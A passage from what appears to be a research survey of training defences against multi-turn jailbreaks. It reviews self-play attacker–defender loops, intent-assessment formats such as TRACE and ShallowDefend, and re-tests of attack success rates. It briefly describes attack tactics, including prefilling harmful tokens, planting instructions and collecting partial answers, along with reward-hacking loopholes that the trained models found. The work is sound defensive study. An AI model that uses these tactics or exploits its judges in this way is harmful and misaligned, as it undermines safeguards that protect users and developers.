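| Zephyr | ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Zephyr | Red Queen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

The first round produced 63% of the total reduction in attack success rate (ASR) against the final attacker on Zephyr and 70% on Llama-2. When Guo and colleagues ran HARM for three rounds as a baseline, the ASR on Zephyr fell only to 52.5%.

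The final attacker was not quite as new to the defender as an outside attack would be, because in the published algorithm the round-three defender trains on conversations with the round-two attacker, an earlier version of the same model. Nobody trained a fourth attacker against the finished defender, which would be the natural way to check for remaining weaknesses. Later defenders also did not face a much stronger attacker, since its average ASR on six untrained targets rose only from 58.1% after round one to 63.9% after round three.

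The effect on harmless requests is unclear. The paper's text reports a 5.62% increase in false refusals, but its results table shows Zephyr's XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231. If that score is a false-refusal rate, the starting value of 0.283 is also ten times the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model.

Generating the extra continuations adds to the cost. Compared with training on only the last turn, MTSA processes 2,158 tokens instead of 1,792, an increase of 20%. (The paper's 17% comes from dividing the difference by the larger number.)

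### Reinforcement learning on both sides

MTSA builds its pairs between training phases. Two projects from 2026 instead use reinforcement learning, with newly written replies at every step. Both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several replies to one prompt and compares their rewards. Reply i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

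Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) first trains an attacker on 20 ways of rewriting harmful requests. It then alternates between training the attacker and the defender, switching every 15 steps, using 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The attacker rewrites both kinds, so the defender also gets harmless requests that look suspicious.

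The safety classifier Qwen3Guard supplies the rewards. A safe reply gets 1 and a harmful one gets −1. If the original request was harmful, refusing adds 0.5 and not refusing subtracts 0.5. For harmless requests, these adjustments are reversed. For example, if the defender answers an attack with three refusals (1.5 each) and one harmful reply (−1.5), each refusal gets an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful reply gets −1.73. If all four replies are refusals, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from that attack. A safe reply that redirects the user without refusing would get only 0.5, so this reward favours refusals over the partial answers described earlier.

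Training with MAGIC reduced the attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3% on one set of adversarial single prompts. The improvement was much smaller in multi-turn conversations. With ten attempts per goal and at most three turns, X-Teaming's ASR fell from 94.9% (150 of 158 goals) to 85.4% (135 goals), and the share of individual attempts that succeeded fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a multi-turn framework, but in their published algorithm the attacker sends one message and the defender replies once, which may explain the smaller improvement.

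They also prove that every reply is safe in an ideal equilibrium, provided that the defender has a safe option for every prompt. The proof assumes that the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, but training covers only the prompts that the attacker writes.

#### Stronger attackers

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers for conversations of up to five turns, but the defenders it reports were trained only against single-message attacks. Those defenders were also tested on single prompts, so the study doesn't show whether the gains carry over to conversations.

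It does suggest that the attacker's strength matters. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the ASR against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 85.9% to 31.7% after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 21.2% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a weak attacker lets the defender dominate, since deflecting poor attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The defender's replies then all earn nearly the same reward, as in the example of four refusals. Training also made the defender answer fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The share it answered fell from 99.2% to 95.6% with the smaller attacker and to 88.8% with the larger one.

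*GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play on a larger scale. Its attacker still sometimes succeeded against every model it trained against, and it succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models. This difference would be expected if training against the attacker had helped, although the newer models also differ in other ways.

### Is the loop better than a fixed dataset?

None of these studies compares a loop with a static dataset of the same size. MTSA compares training objectives and compares its loop with other loops, but its round-three defender has trained on about three times as many conversations as its round-one defender. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from the extra data.

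Some indirect evidence suggests that new attacks help. When Ren and colleagues more than tripled the dialogues from one generator, the attack success rate fell by only two points, whereas rounds two and three of MTSA lowered it by 19 points on Zephyr and eight on Llama-2. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and training methods differed. Ma and colleagues also applied MTSA's objective to stored dialogues, where it did about as well as DPO on one model and somewhat better on the other, so the objective can be useful without alternating rounds.

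The closest direct test is in *MAGIC*, where Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The attack success rate (ASR) and the "suspicious-looking" column are for WildJailbreak prompts.

| Training | ASR | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
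| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Loop, attacker without initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full loop | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full loop had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the four trained versions, but its advantage was that the model still answered almost all the harmless prompts. A changing attacker may therefore help the defender more with telling harmful requests from harmless ones than with resisting attacks. A fixed attacker can still write new prompts throughout training, so it differs from a fixed dataset.

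Skipping the attacker's initial training lowered the ASR in *MAGIC* but raised it from 21.8% to 32.1% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. Their figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so neither result is conclusive.

### How the loop can fail

#### The attacker settles on one tactic

An attacker that earns its reward with one approach tends to keep using it, so the defender is then trained against only that approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO narrowed their attacker to a few ways of framing a request. They tried two remedies that encourage more varied word choices, but one was hard to tune and helped only slightly, and the other left the main tactic unchanged.

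This may explain why their defenders did poorly on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are jailbreaks written by people. The ASR on these prompts fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, even with the stronger attacker. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies or adding outside jailbreaks to the defender's training.

MTSA rewards variety, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can't go far beyond the templates it started from. The attacker is also most effective early in a conversation. The average harmfulness of the replies it drew, on a five-point scale, peaked at 3.49 on turn 3 and fell to 2.15 by turn 8. A defender trained against it would encounter few attacks that succeed late.

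#### The defender forgets earlier attacks

If each round trains only on the latest attacks, the defender may lose its resistance to older ones, and the attacker can go back to them. The MTSA results show no sign of this for ActorAttack or Red Queen, whose attack success rates fell in every round. But Guo and colleagues did not report tests of later defenders against the attackers from rounds one and two.

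In *MAGIC*, the trained attacker succeeded on 58.0% of 600 requests against the original model and 9.0% against the finished defender. The untrained attacker's success rate fell from 37.3% to 10.5%. The defender therefore adapted especially well to the attacker it trained against, but it also became much more resistant to the untrained one. A developer could reduce the risk of forgetting by mixing dialogues from earlier rounds into each new training set.

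#### Both sides learn the judge's errors

Judge errors affect fixed datasets too, but in a loop both models train to improve their scores, so they can learn to exploit those errors. Ma and colleagues object that judge-based rewards bring the judge's errors into training and conflate the training reward with the measure of success. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one simple exploit, in which the defender changes language and the scorer could misjudge the reply as a result. They give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin.

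The *MAGIC* results suggest how large the effect on reported safety can be. Qwen3Guard supplied the training rewards and was also the main judge in the tests. On plain HarmBench requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of about 25% according to both Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o. After training, the ASR was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's finer scoring, which may be part of the reason. But the gap appeared only after training, which would also be expected if the defender had learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard in particular.

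## Training a model to judge intent across the conversation

The methods described so far train the model's replies and leave any judgement it makes about the user's intent implicit. Two projects from 2026 have the model write down its judgement of the conversation so far and commit to an action, such as answering or refusing, before each reply. Developers can then train that judgement directly and read it when the model makes a mistake.

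### How TRACE reaches a decision

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) train a model to write two blocks at every turn: an assessment, which the user never sees, and an answer. The assessment always follows the same order:

1. The model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, called cues, and the turns where they occur.
2. It makes the best case that the user's purpose is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
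3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It states an action, which follows from the risk score by a fixed rule.

There are 11 possible cues, in four families:

| Family | Cues |
|---|---|
| Social pressure | Building rapport, emotional pressure, claims of authority, research or teaching as a pretext |
| Structure of the conversation | Gradual escalation, splitting a task, approaching the goal through something related to it |
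| Reframing | Fiction and hypotheticals, presenting the request as routine |
| Evasion | Using earlier refusals or concessions as leverage, hiding the request in code or euphemism |

Several of these match generators described earlier, including gradual escalation (Crescendo) and the indirect approach (ActorBreaker).

The two readings in step 2 come from a technique for intelligence analysts, who compare rival explanations side by side to avoid settling on the first one that fits. Scoring each reading independently distinguishes strong but conflicting evidence (8 and 8) from a lack of evidence either way (2 and 2), whereas a single ratio would be 1 in both cases.

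| Risk score | Conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Allow |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, harmless purpose | Allow |
| 3 | Heading towards harm | Caution |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful content | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

"Allow" means a full answer, and "caution" means general information without operational detail. Under the model's instructions, a score of 3 or higher requires the turns together to show a harmful direction that no single turn reveals. A score of 4 or higher normally means a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would have to contain harmful content.

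In the earlier five-turn conversation, turns 1 to 3 would presumably score 1 or 2. Turn 4 would score 3 if the model could answer it usefully in general terms, and turn 5 would score 4. At a score of 3, an honest user such as the ticket fan would get a partial answer instead of a refusal.

The model assesses intent again at every turn. Its input contains the earlier messages and answers but not the earlier assessments, so at turn 4 it has to judge intent from the conversation itself.

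### The dialogues and their labels

Miah and colleagues collected 7,000 dialogues:

| Kind | Number | Source | Answers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4,000 | Five generators, each with three attacker–target pairs | The target's own reply, or a refusal where the label is "decline" |
| Benign | 2,400 | Public chat datasets | The original replies |
| Sensitive but benign | 600 | Harmless prompts from OR-Bench, with up to three earlier turns added | Written by the annotating model |

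The attacks cover 300 harmful goals, 120 of which the researchers reserved for the final tests. In the sensitive-but-benign dialogues, the added turns build gradually to the OR-Bench prompt, as an attack would. This should make the model less likely to refuse because of escalation alone.

A dialogue of T turns becomes T separate examples, as in the expansion described earlier. Training used about 4,900 of the dialogues, which gave 12,500 examples for SFT and 5,700 for reinforcement learning (RL).

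Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessment for each example. To check its labels, two graduate students independently labelled 200 of the examples. On the choice of action, they agreed with each other at 0.92 and with Claude at 0.82 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of Claude's labels therefore seem reasonable. The researchers point out that a one-point difference in the risk score can change the action, which makes the action labels less reliable than the scores.

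SafeMTData puts a refusal where the target first replied harmfully, while TRACE puts one wherever the annotator decides the request calls for it, even if the target answered safely. At "caution" turns, however, TRACE keeps the target's original reply. Those replies came from models that had not been told to hold back detail, so the SFT data may contain fuller answers than the label calls for.

The SFT loss covers both the assessment and the answer. If an assessment is 500 tokens long and the refusal after it is 40, the refusal makes up only 7% of the loss, so this stage mostly teaches the model to write assessments.

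### The RL rewards

In the RL stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes eight assessments and answers for each example. Each output gets three rewards, for the risk score (weighted 0.3), the cues (0.2) and behaviour (0.5). An output that doesn't follow the required format gets −2 on all three.

The reward for the risk score depends on its distance from Claude's label. For a turn that Claude scored 4, it works out as follows:

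| Model's score | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 1.0 |
| 5 | One too high | −0.2 |
| 3 | One too low | −0.4 |
| 1 or 2 | Two or more too low | −1.0 |

The penalty is larger for scoring one point too low than one point too high because the researchers consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm. This difference has only a mild effect. Suppose the right score is either 3 or 4, and it is 4 with probability p. Answering 4 earns 1.2p − 0.2 on average, and answering 3 earns 1 − 1.4p, so 4 is the better answer once p exceeds 46%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%.

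The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the error changes the model's action. The model receives −0.4 for scoring an openly harmful request 4 instead of 5, even though it declines either way. It receives the same penalty for scoring a disguised request 3 instead of 4, which turns a refusal into a partial answer.

The cue reward is the number of correct cues minus half a point for each cue missed or invented, with the result divided by the number of cues in Claude's label. If Claude listed escalation and a research pretext, and the model lists escalation and a claim of authority, the reward is (1 − 0.5 × 2)/2 = 0. If Claude listed no cues, the model gets a reward of 1 for also listing none.

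The behaviour reward comes mainly from a judge, Qwen3-8B, which rates whether the reply refuses, whether it contains useful information, and how harmful it is. Claude's label determines which combination of ratings is rewarded. If the label is "allow" or "caution", a refusal earns −1, the same as a harmful answer. If it is "decline", the reward is the average of separate marks for the three ratings, so a reply can't get full marks just because the judge wrongly rates it harmless. For example, a harmful answer presented as fiction might get +1 on harm but −1 for complying and −1 for being informative, for an average of −0.33.

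This formula can also penalize constructive refusals. The model is instructed to offer a related alternative when it declines. But if the judge counts that alternative as useful information, the marks are 1, −1 and 1, which average 0.33, while a bare refusal scores 1.

(The researchers say that they normalise the three rewards separately, to preserve differences that a single total would hide. As printed, their formula subtracts each reward's group average and then adds up the weighted results. This is the same as subtracting the average from the weighted total, so the separate step changes nothing.)

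In one variant of the method, Miah and colleagues replaced the three ratings with a single harm rating and removed the sensitive-but-benign examples from the RL data. X-Teaming's attack success rate was 0.8%, compared with 20.8% for the full method, but the model refused many more harmless prompts. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

### Results, turn by turn

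The researchers tested the model with seven live multi-turn attacks on the 120 reserved goals. Five of the seven had also produced training data.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% |
| After SFT | 29.0% |
| After SFT and RL | 14.5% |

The same recipe lowered the average ASR on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. The strongest competing defence, STAIR, had an average ASR of 31.4% on Llama. STAIR also reasons before it replies, but its training used only single requests. After SFT alone, TRACE's average ASR was only slightly lower than STAIR's, so most of its lead came from the RL stage, which added new examples as well as rewards.

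These figures don't isolate the benefit of written assessments, because the comparison doesn't include the same model trained on the same dialogues and refusals without the assessments. The test attacks may also resemble the training data in style, since Qwen3-32B was the main attacker in the tests and wrote the user's messages for two of the three attacker–target pairs used in training.

The model's assessments change as attacks progress. In attacks, it flagged at least one cue at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the rate stayed near zero throughout benign conversations. It chose "allow" at 97% of first turns in attacks and "decline" at 76% of seventh turns. A developer would want this pattern because the opening questions in these attacks are usually harmless.

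Part of the rise may be a selection effect. An X-Teaming or Crescendo conversation ends when the attack succeeds, so those that reach turn 7 are the ones the model has resisted so far. The benign conversations also appear to be ordinary ones that would rarely raise a sensitive topic, so their near-zero rate may not confirm, as Miah and colleagues say it does, that the cues respond to manipulation rather than to sensitive topics.

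The harmful and harmless readings matter most in unclear cases. Among turns where the harmful reading scored 5 or 6, the action shifted gradually from "decline" to "allow" as the harmless reading's score rose from 2 to 8.

Assessments average 251 tokens per turn in benign conversations and 521 in attacks. Within attacks, the average is 403 tokens when the model allows the request, 640 when it chooses caution and 687 when it declines. For a benign user who gets a 300-token answer, the model writes nearly twice as much text as it would without the assessment, and the answer starts only after the assessment is complete. STAIR uses more tokens, averaging 594 in benign conversations.

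### ShallowDefend: a decision that a rule can check

Ma and colleagues compared their defence, ShallowDefend, with other methods trained on the same dialogues. It builds on the finding, described earlier, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. ShallowDefend puts an explicit decision at the start, where training has the most influence, whereas other researchers have tried to extend the effect further into the reply.

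Their format is much shorter than TRACE's. The model writes one line about the user's intent and the harm that could follow, one line with its decision, and then the reply. In the main version, the decision is either "comply" or "refuse".

Because the decision is a fixed word in a known place, a simple rule can supply the reward. Each training dialogue grew from a seed that is known to be harmful or benign, so the developers know which decision should come at the end:

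R is 1 if the decision at the final turn matches the seed's label and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise.

The reward doesn't depend on a judge, so the model can't learn to exploit a judge's errors, as MAGIC's defender may have done. It also takes very little compute. Any remaining errors come from the labels. For example, if an attack drifts off topic and ends with a harmless question, the rule still requires a refusal.

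Ma and colleagues had to close two loopholes:

- **Completeness guard:** without the condition that the reply is not empty, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.
- **Length cap:** with only a limit on the whole conversation, the model learned to pad its early replies until no room was left for the difficult final turn. Each turn now has a limit of 2,048 tokens.

The cap may not completely close the second loophole, because the total budget of 12,288 tokens covers only six replies of maximum length and the conversations run to seven turns.

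A reward of 0 or 1 also affects how many samples the training needs. Ma and colleagues train with GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same reward. If the model is right 95% of the time, every reply would be correct in 81% of groups of four, but in only 44% of groups of 16, the size they use.

In a second version, HarmBench's classifier scores the reply itself, and the model may also redirect the user safely. The researchers leave redirection out of the rule-based version because it would give a harmful conversation two acceptable labels. But a rule could accept either label, so the omission seems to be more a choice than a limitation.

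#### Rewarding only the last turn

Both versions reward only the final turn, on the grounds that the harmful request comes there and the earlier turns are easy. When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all turns, the model became less safe but refused fewer harmless requests.

*Not All Turns Matter* criticises defences of this general kind for not assigning credit precisely to individual turns, so they may miss risk that builds up in the middle of a conversation. ShallowDefend is open to this criticism because a model that gives away harmful detail at turn 4 and refuses at turn 5 still receives the full reward. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) examines the underlying question of how far back across the turns a training reward needs to reach.

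The final-turn rule also doesn't solve the labelling problem with decomposed requests, because the same text would require a refusal if it came from the forger's seed and an answer if it came from the fan's.

### The prompt and the training

The system prompt that describes the format has its own effect, so Ma and colleagues also tested it on untrained models. The table gives the average share of safe replies across five sets of stored attacks for the version with the rule-based reward.

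| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| Format in the prompt, no training | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Format in the prompt, with training | 90.4% | 93.4% |

On Llama, the prompt added about 6 points and training added another 24. On Qwen, the prompt added about 26 points, compared with 22 from training. A developer could therefore get a good part of the benefit on some models without any training, by asking for an assessment first.

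The prompt's effect on Llama is probably even smaller than it looks because, as noted earlier, the original model's baseline is doubtful. Averaging the paper's results for each of five other judges gives a gain of 0 to 5 points from the prompt and a further 14 to 31 from training.

Small changes to the prompt matter too. With a prompt that offered safe redirection as a third choice, the untrained Llama scored only 60.5%, hardly better than with no prompt. After training with this prompt and the classifier's reward, Llama scored 92.9% and Qwen scored 87.6%. The rule-based reward, which uses no judge, therefore did slightly worse than the classifier's reward on one model and better on the other.

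An attacker who could react to the refusals might do better than these stored attacks.

### Does the written reasoning drive the reply?

A model can write a sensible assessment and a safe reply without the assessment causing the reply. The model may already be set to refuse before it writes anything, in which case the assessment only justifies the refusal. This is quite plausible, since Husieva and Alvarez found signs of harmfulness in the hidden states of models that did not write assessments.

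Miah and colleagues raise this risk, and they ask for both readings before the score partly to prevent it. But none of their tests removes or alters an assessment to see whether the answer changes. Their rewards push the assessment and the answer separately towards Claude's labels, so the two would tend to agree after training even if the answer didn't depend on the assessment.

Ma and colleagues tested causation more directly. On the last turns of 104 attacks, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with a standard text ending in a decision they chose, and let the model write only the reply.

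| Forced decision | Untrained model with the format | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | All replies safe | Not informative, as it would usually refuse anyway |
| Comply | Safety collapses | Remains far safer than the untrained model |

In the untrained models, the written decision clearly controls the reply, but the trained models are different. When the researchers forced the Llama version trained with the rule-based reward to write "comply", its replies were almost as safe as when it decided for itself. They conclude that training had strengthened the reply as well as the decision. This is good for safety, but it means the written decision no longer controls whether this model gives a harmful answer. The researchers could test whether the decision still controls anything by forcing the model to write "refuse" on harmless requests and checking whether it then refuses.

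A test of random sampling gives similar evidence for the untrained Llama. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,248 replies to direct harmful requests under various settings. In the few cases where the decision changed to "comply", about two thirds of the replies were harmful, compared with almost none where it stayed "refuse". The trained models almost never changed to "comply".

The decision seems to matter more than the assessment before it. Without the decision line, safety fell on every test, and on human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Without the assessment, safety fell much less, but the model refused more harmless requests, so the assessment may help mainly in telling sensitive requests from harmful ones. The researchers also trained the model only on the tokens up to and including the decision, and its replies still became safer. This is fairly strong evidence that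 the decision has some influence during training, even if the fully trained model depends on it less.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker than they claim. They compared the word probabilities of the trained and untrained models at each position and found that the differences peaked around where the decision usually appears, then faded. But they measured this on replies by the original model, which doesn't use the format, so the text at those positions contained no assessment or decision. The peak therefore can't show that training acted on either one.

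### What an attacker could do with the format

The format gives attackers a new target. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the format could try to extract or manipulate the assessment by planting instructions in a message, or could write requests that avoid the 11 cues. Avoiding the cues may not be enough, because the model is instructed not to base the risk score on the number of cues it finds.

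A more basic weakness is that the attacker supplies most of the evidence. In unclear cases, TRACE's action depends on how plausible the harmless reading is, so a convincing cover story helps the attacker. The "caution" action could also help the attacker, because training penalizes refusals there. An attacker who keeps every message at a score of 3 would get a series of partial answers, which might add up to something harmful, as in the decomposition attacks.

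An attacker who could read the assessment could see how each new wording affected the decision and adjust the next attempt. TRACE hides the assessment, but ShallowDefend's two lines appear as ordinary text before the reply, so a provider would have to strip them out.

Some attackers can also write the beginning of the model's reply, for example by running an open model themselves. Ma and colleagues simulated this by forcing "refuse" and then adding the first few tokens of a harmful answer. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama resisted short insertions well but weakened as they grew longer, and the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one. The researchers exclude such attackers from their threat model, which is reasonable for a hosted chat service but not for downloadable weights.

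None of these tests used an attacker with information about the format. The attackers used against TRACE reacted to its answers, but their set-up included no description of the cues, the scores or the hidden assessment.

### Changing one earlier message

To judge a conversation as a whole, a model must treat the same final message differently when the history differs. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this in current frontier models in *DailySafe*, using everyday hazards instead of attacks. Their benchmark contains 195 conversations, with images, in which a well-meaning user works through a practical task over three or four turns. In one example, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it.

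For 60 of these conversations, the researchers wrote two versions of one earlier user message, one that keeps the risk and one that removes it. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies stayed the same. In one pair, the user plans to drive a vehicle that is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres. Each model answered both versions three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 classified the final replies.

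| Model | Advised going ahead, risk present | Advised going ahead, risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

Changing one message raised the rate by 64 to 72 percentage points, so all four models use the earlier conversation when they answer. The increase was still 57 to 66 points in the half of the pairs where the assistant's earlier replies were only neutral acknowledgements, so the effect doesn't depend on the models having discussed the risk earlier.

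The models make different kinds of mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely approved a dangerous step, but it didn't simply go ahead in more than a quarter of the safe versions. GPT-6 Sol was more willing to go ahead in both the safe and dangerous versions. Claude also judged the responses, which may have affected its own results. A check against human judgements found about 90% agreement on safety, but it covered the main benchmark, not this classification.

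The test provides limited evidence about attacks because its users are honest and the hazard depends on a stated fact, such as a vehicle's height, rather than a hidden purpose. An attacker can claim whatever makes a request look safe. The results show that these models can use an earlier message to judge a later one, but not that they can tell when the earlier message is a lie.

Smaller models did far worse on the full benchmark. Deng and colleagues counted a conversation as safe only if the model handled the risk properly and gave no unsafe advice at any turn. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each met this standard in about 92% to 93% of conversations, compared with 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 6.2% for its version that reasons before answering. Combining all the user's messages into one request made little difference on average across the 16 models tested, so spreading the information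 over several turns was not the main obstacle.

Training on existing safety data did little to help the two small models. Fine-tuning on written safety reasoning raised the instruct version to 7.9% and the reasoning version to 7.7%. Reinforcement learning with rule-based safety rewards raised the instruct version to 4.3% but lowered the reasoning version to 5.1%. Neither method trained on conversations like DailySafe's, so dialogues built for the purpose might still help. Poor vision only partly explains the low scores, because both original models stayed below 10% even when written descriptions replaced the images.

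## Attacks the training data did not contain

A model trained on attack dialogues will meet attackers who want something else, use another method or change tactics when it refuses. Researchers can check for these differences with four kinds of test:

- **New seed behaviours:** the attack method is familiar, but the harmful goal was not in the training data.
- **Unseen attacks:** the attack method produced none of the training dialogues.
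- **Human attackers:** people write the user's messages.
- **Adaptive attacks:** the attacker reacts to the defended model's replies, or someone has optimised the attacker against that model.

Passing one test doesn't imply passing the others, and some studies don't run even the easiest one. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) built training dialogues from all 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. They drew their test goals from the same benchmark, so the fine-tuned models had apparently trained on every test goal.

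The table shows which tests each study ran on models trained on stored dialogues.

| Study | New behaviours | Unseen attacks | Human-written attacks | Attacker reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Yes | Yes | Single messages only | Yes |
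| Miah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, replayed | No |
| Hung and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

Ren and colleagues tested SafeMTData on new behaviours, but only with attacks from ActorBreaker, which had also generated the dataset. No study in the table had people attack the trained model live, and apparently none trained an attacker against it.

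### Seven attacks on one model

The TRACE paper has the broadest re-test. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Miah and colleagues ran their seven attacks against their own defence and several others, including STAIR, X-Guard, a model fine-tuned on XGuard-Train, and a model trained with Red Queen Guard. The table gives the ASR of each attack.

| Attack | Undefended | X-Guard | Red Queen Guard | STAIR | TRACE |
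|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 30.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

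X-Guard did surprisingly badly against X-Teaming, which generated its training data. Rahman and colleagues had reported an ASR of 22.6% for this pairing, or 52.2% when X-Teaming searched longer, and the re-test result is closer to the second figure. Training on X-Teaming's dialogues eliminated only 36% of X-Teaming's successes, but more than half of those of Crescendo, ActorAttack, FITD and AMA, none of which had supplied training data. An attack's strength seems to matter at least as much here as whether the training data included it.

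Red Queen Guard transferred better than might be expected from its 40 fixed templates. It had a lower attack success rate than X-Guard on four of the seven attacks, although the model may just have become more likely to refuse in general. It gave almost no protection against ICON, which places the harmful request inside an authoritative-looking framework. Red Queen also relies on a respectable framing, so the model may have learned to recognize Red Queen's particular cover stories but not others.

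#### TRACE on its two unseen attacks

TRACE's training data came from the first five attacks in the table. It did not include FITD, which builds up from small requests, or AMA, which searches over many attempts. TRACE's average ASR was 12.5% on the five familiar attacks and 19.6% on the two unseen ones. The unseen attacks succeeded less often before training, so it is fairer to compare the share of successes that training eliminated. That share was 84% for the familiar attacks and 70% for the unseen ones, so most of the protection carried over.

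TRACE compares less favorably with STAIR. STAIR had trained only on single requests, so all seven attacks were new to it. TRACE's average ASR was 23 points lower than STAIR's on the five attacks TRACE had trained on, but only 2.5 points lower on the other two. On AMA, one of those two, the difference was a single goal out of 120. Much of TRACE's overall advantage thus comes from attacks represented in its training data, especially ICON, where STAIR failed on 69.2% of goals and TRACE on 1.7%.

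#### The attacker's effort

Attack success rate (ASR) does not measure the attacker's effort. Miah and colleagues divide the attacker's average effort per goal by the ASR to get the effort per success, then compare this with the effort per success on the undefended model. They measure effort in turns, attempts or search steps, depending on the attack. Suppose an attack on the undefended model uses four turns per goal and succeeds on 80% of goals, so it takes five turns per success. If training raises the average to six turns and lowers the ASR to 20%, the attack takes 30 turns per success, six times as many.

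By this measure, TRACE multiplied the attacker's effort by 3.1 (AMA) to 121.9 (ICON). The ICON figure is fragile because it depends on just two successes, and a third would have reduced it to about 80. X-Guard's multipliers range from 1.6 to 3.1, so an attacker who doesn't mind which goals succeed could offset its protection with about three times the effort, which is not much for an automated attack.

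### A learned attacker

*Not All Turns Matter* contains a second re-test, of SafeMTData and MUSE-D on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version of the model on each dataset and attacked both versions with 159 HarmBench goals. They used ActorAttack, MUSE and the study's own attacker, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write attack messages. Each attack had one attempt per goal and at most five turns.

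| Training data | ActorAttack | MUSE | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17% | 51.57% | 87.84% |
| SafeMTData | 3.14% | 9.43% | 28.30% |
| MUSE-D | 30.81% | 6.28% | 50.94% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that generated it. With SafeMTData, ActorAttack succeeded in 5 of 159 cases (3.1%), but the learned attacker's attack success rate (ASR) was still nine times as high. MUSE-D reduced MUSE's ASR to 6.28%, but ActorAttack's was still 30.81% and the learned attacker's was 50.94%.

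The ninefold gap makes SafeMTData look worse than it is, because the learned attacker succeeded much more often before fine-tuning. SafeMTData eliminated 93% of ActorAttack's successes, 82% of MUSE's and 68% of the learned attacker's, so it transferred fairly well. For MUSE-D, the corresponding shares were 35%, 88% and 42%.

The result for MUSE-D is also less certain than it appears. Yan and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested MUSE-D on Qwen2.5-7B, with attack success rates of 14.5% for ActorAttack and 47.5% for MUSE. Both studies used HarmBench goals, but they may have used different judges or settings. The limit of five turns and one attempt may also have restricted MUSE, which depends on search, more than it restricted ActorAttack. Until someone reconciles the two results, it is hard to say which attacks MUSE-D protects against.

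#### Training the attacker on its target

The learned attacker adjusts each message to the target's replies, which makes it adaptive in one sense. But it seems to have trained against the original Qwen2.5-7B, not the defended versions. Its performance on other models suggests how much this could matter:

| Target | Attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B | Attacker trained on the target itself |
|---|---|---|
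| gpt-oss-20b | 43.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 79.7% |

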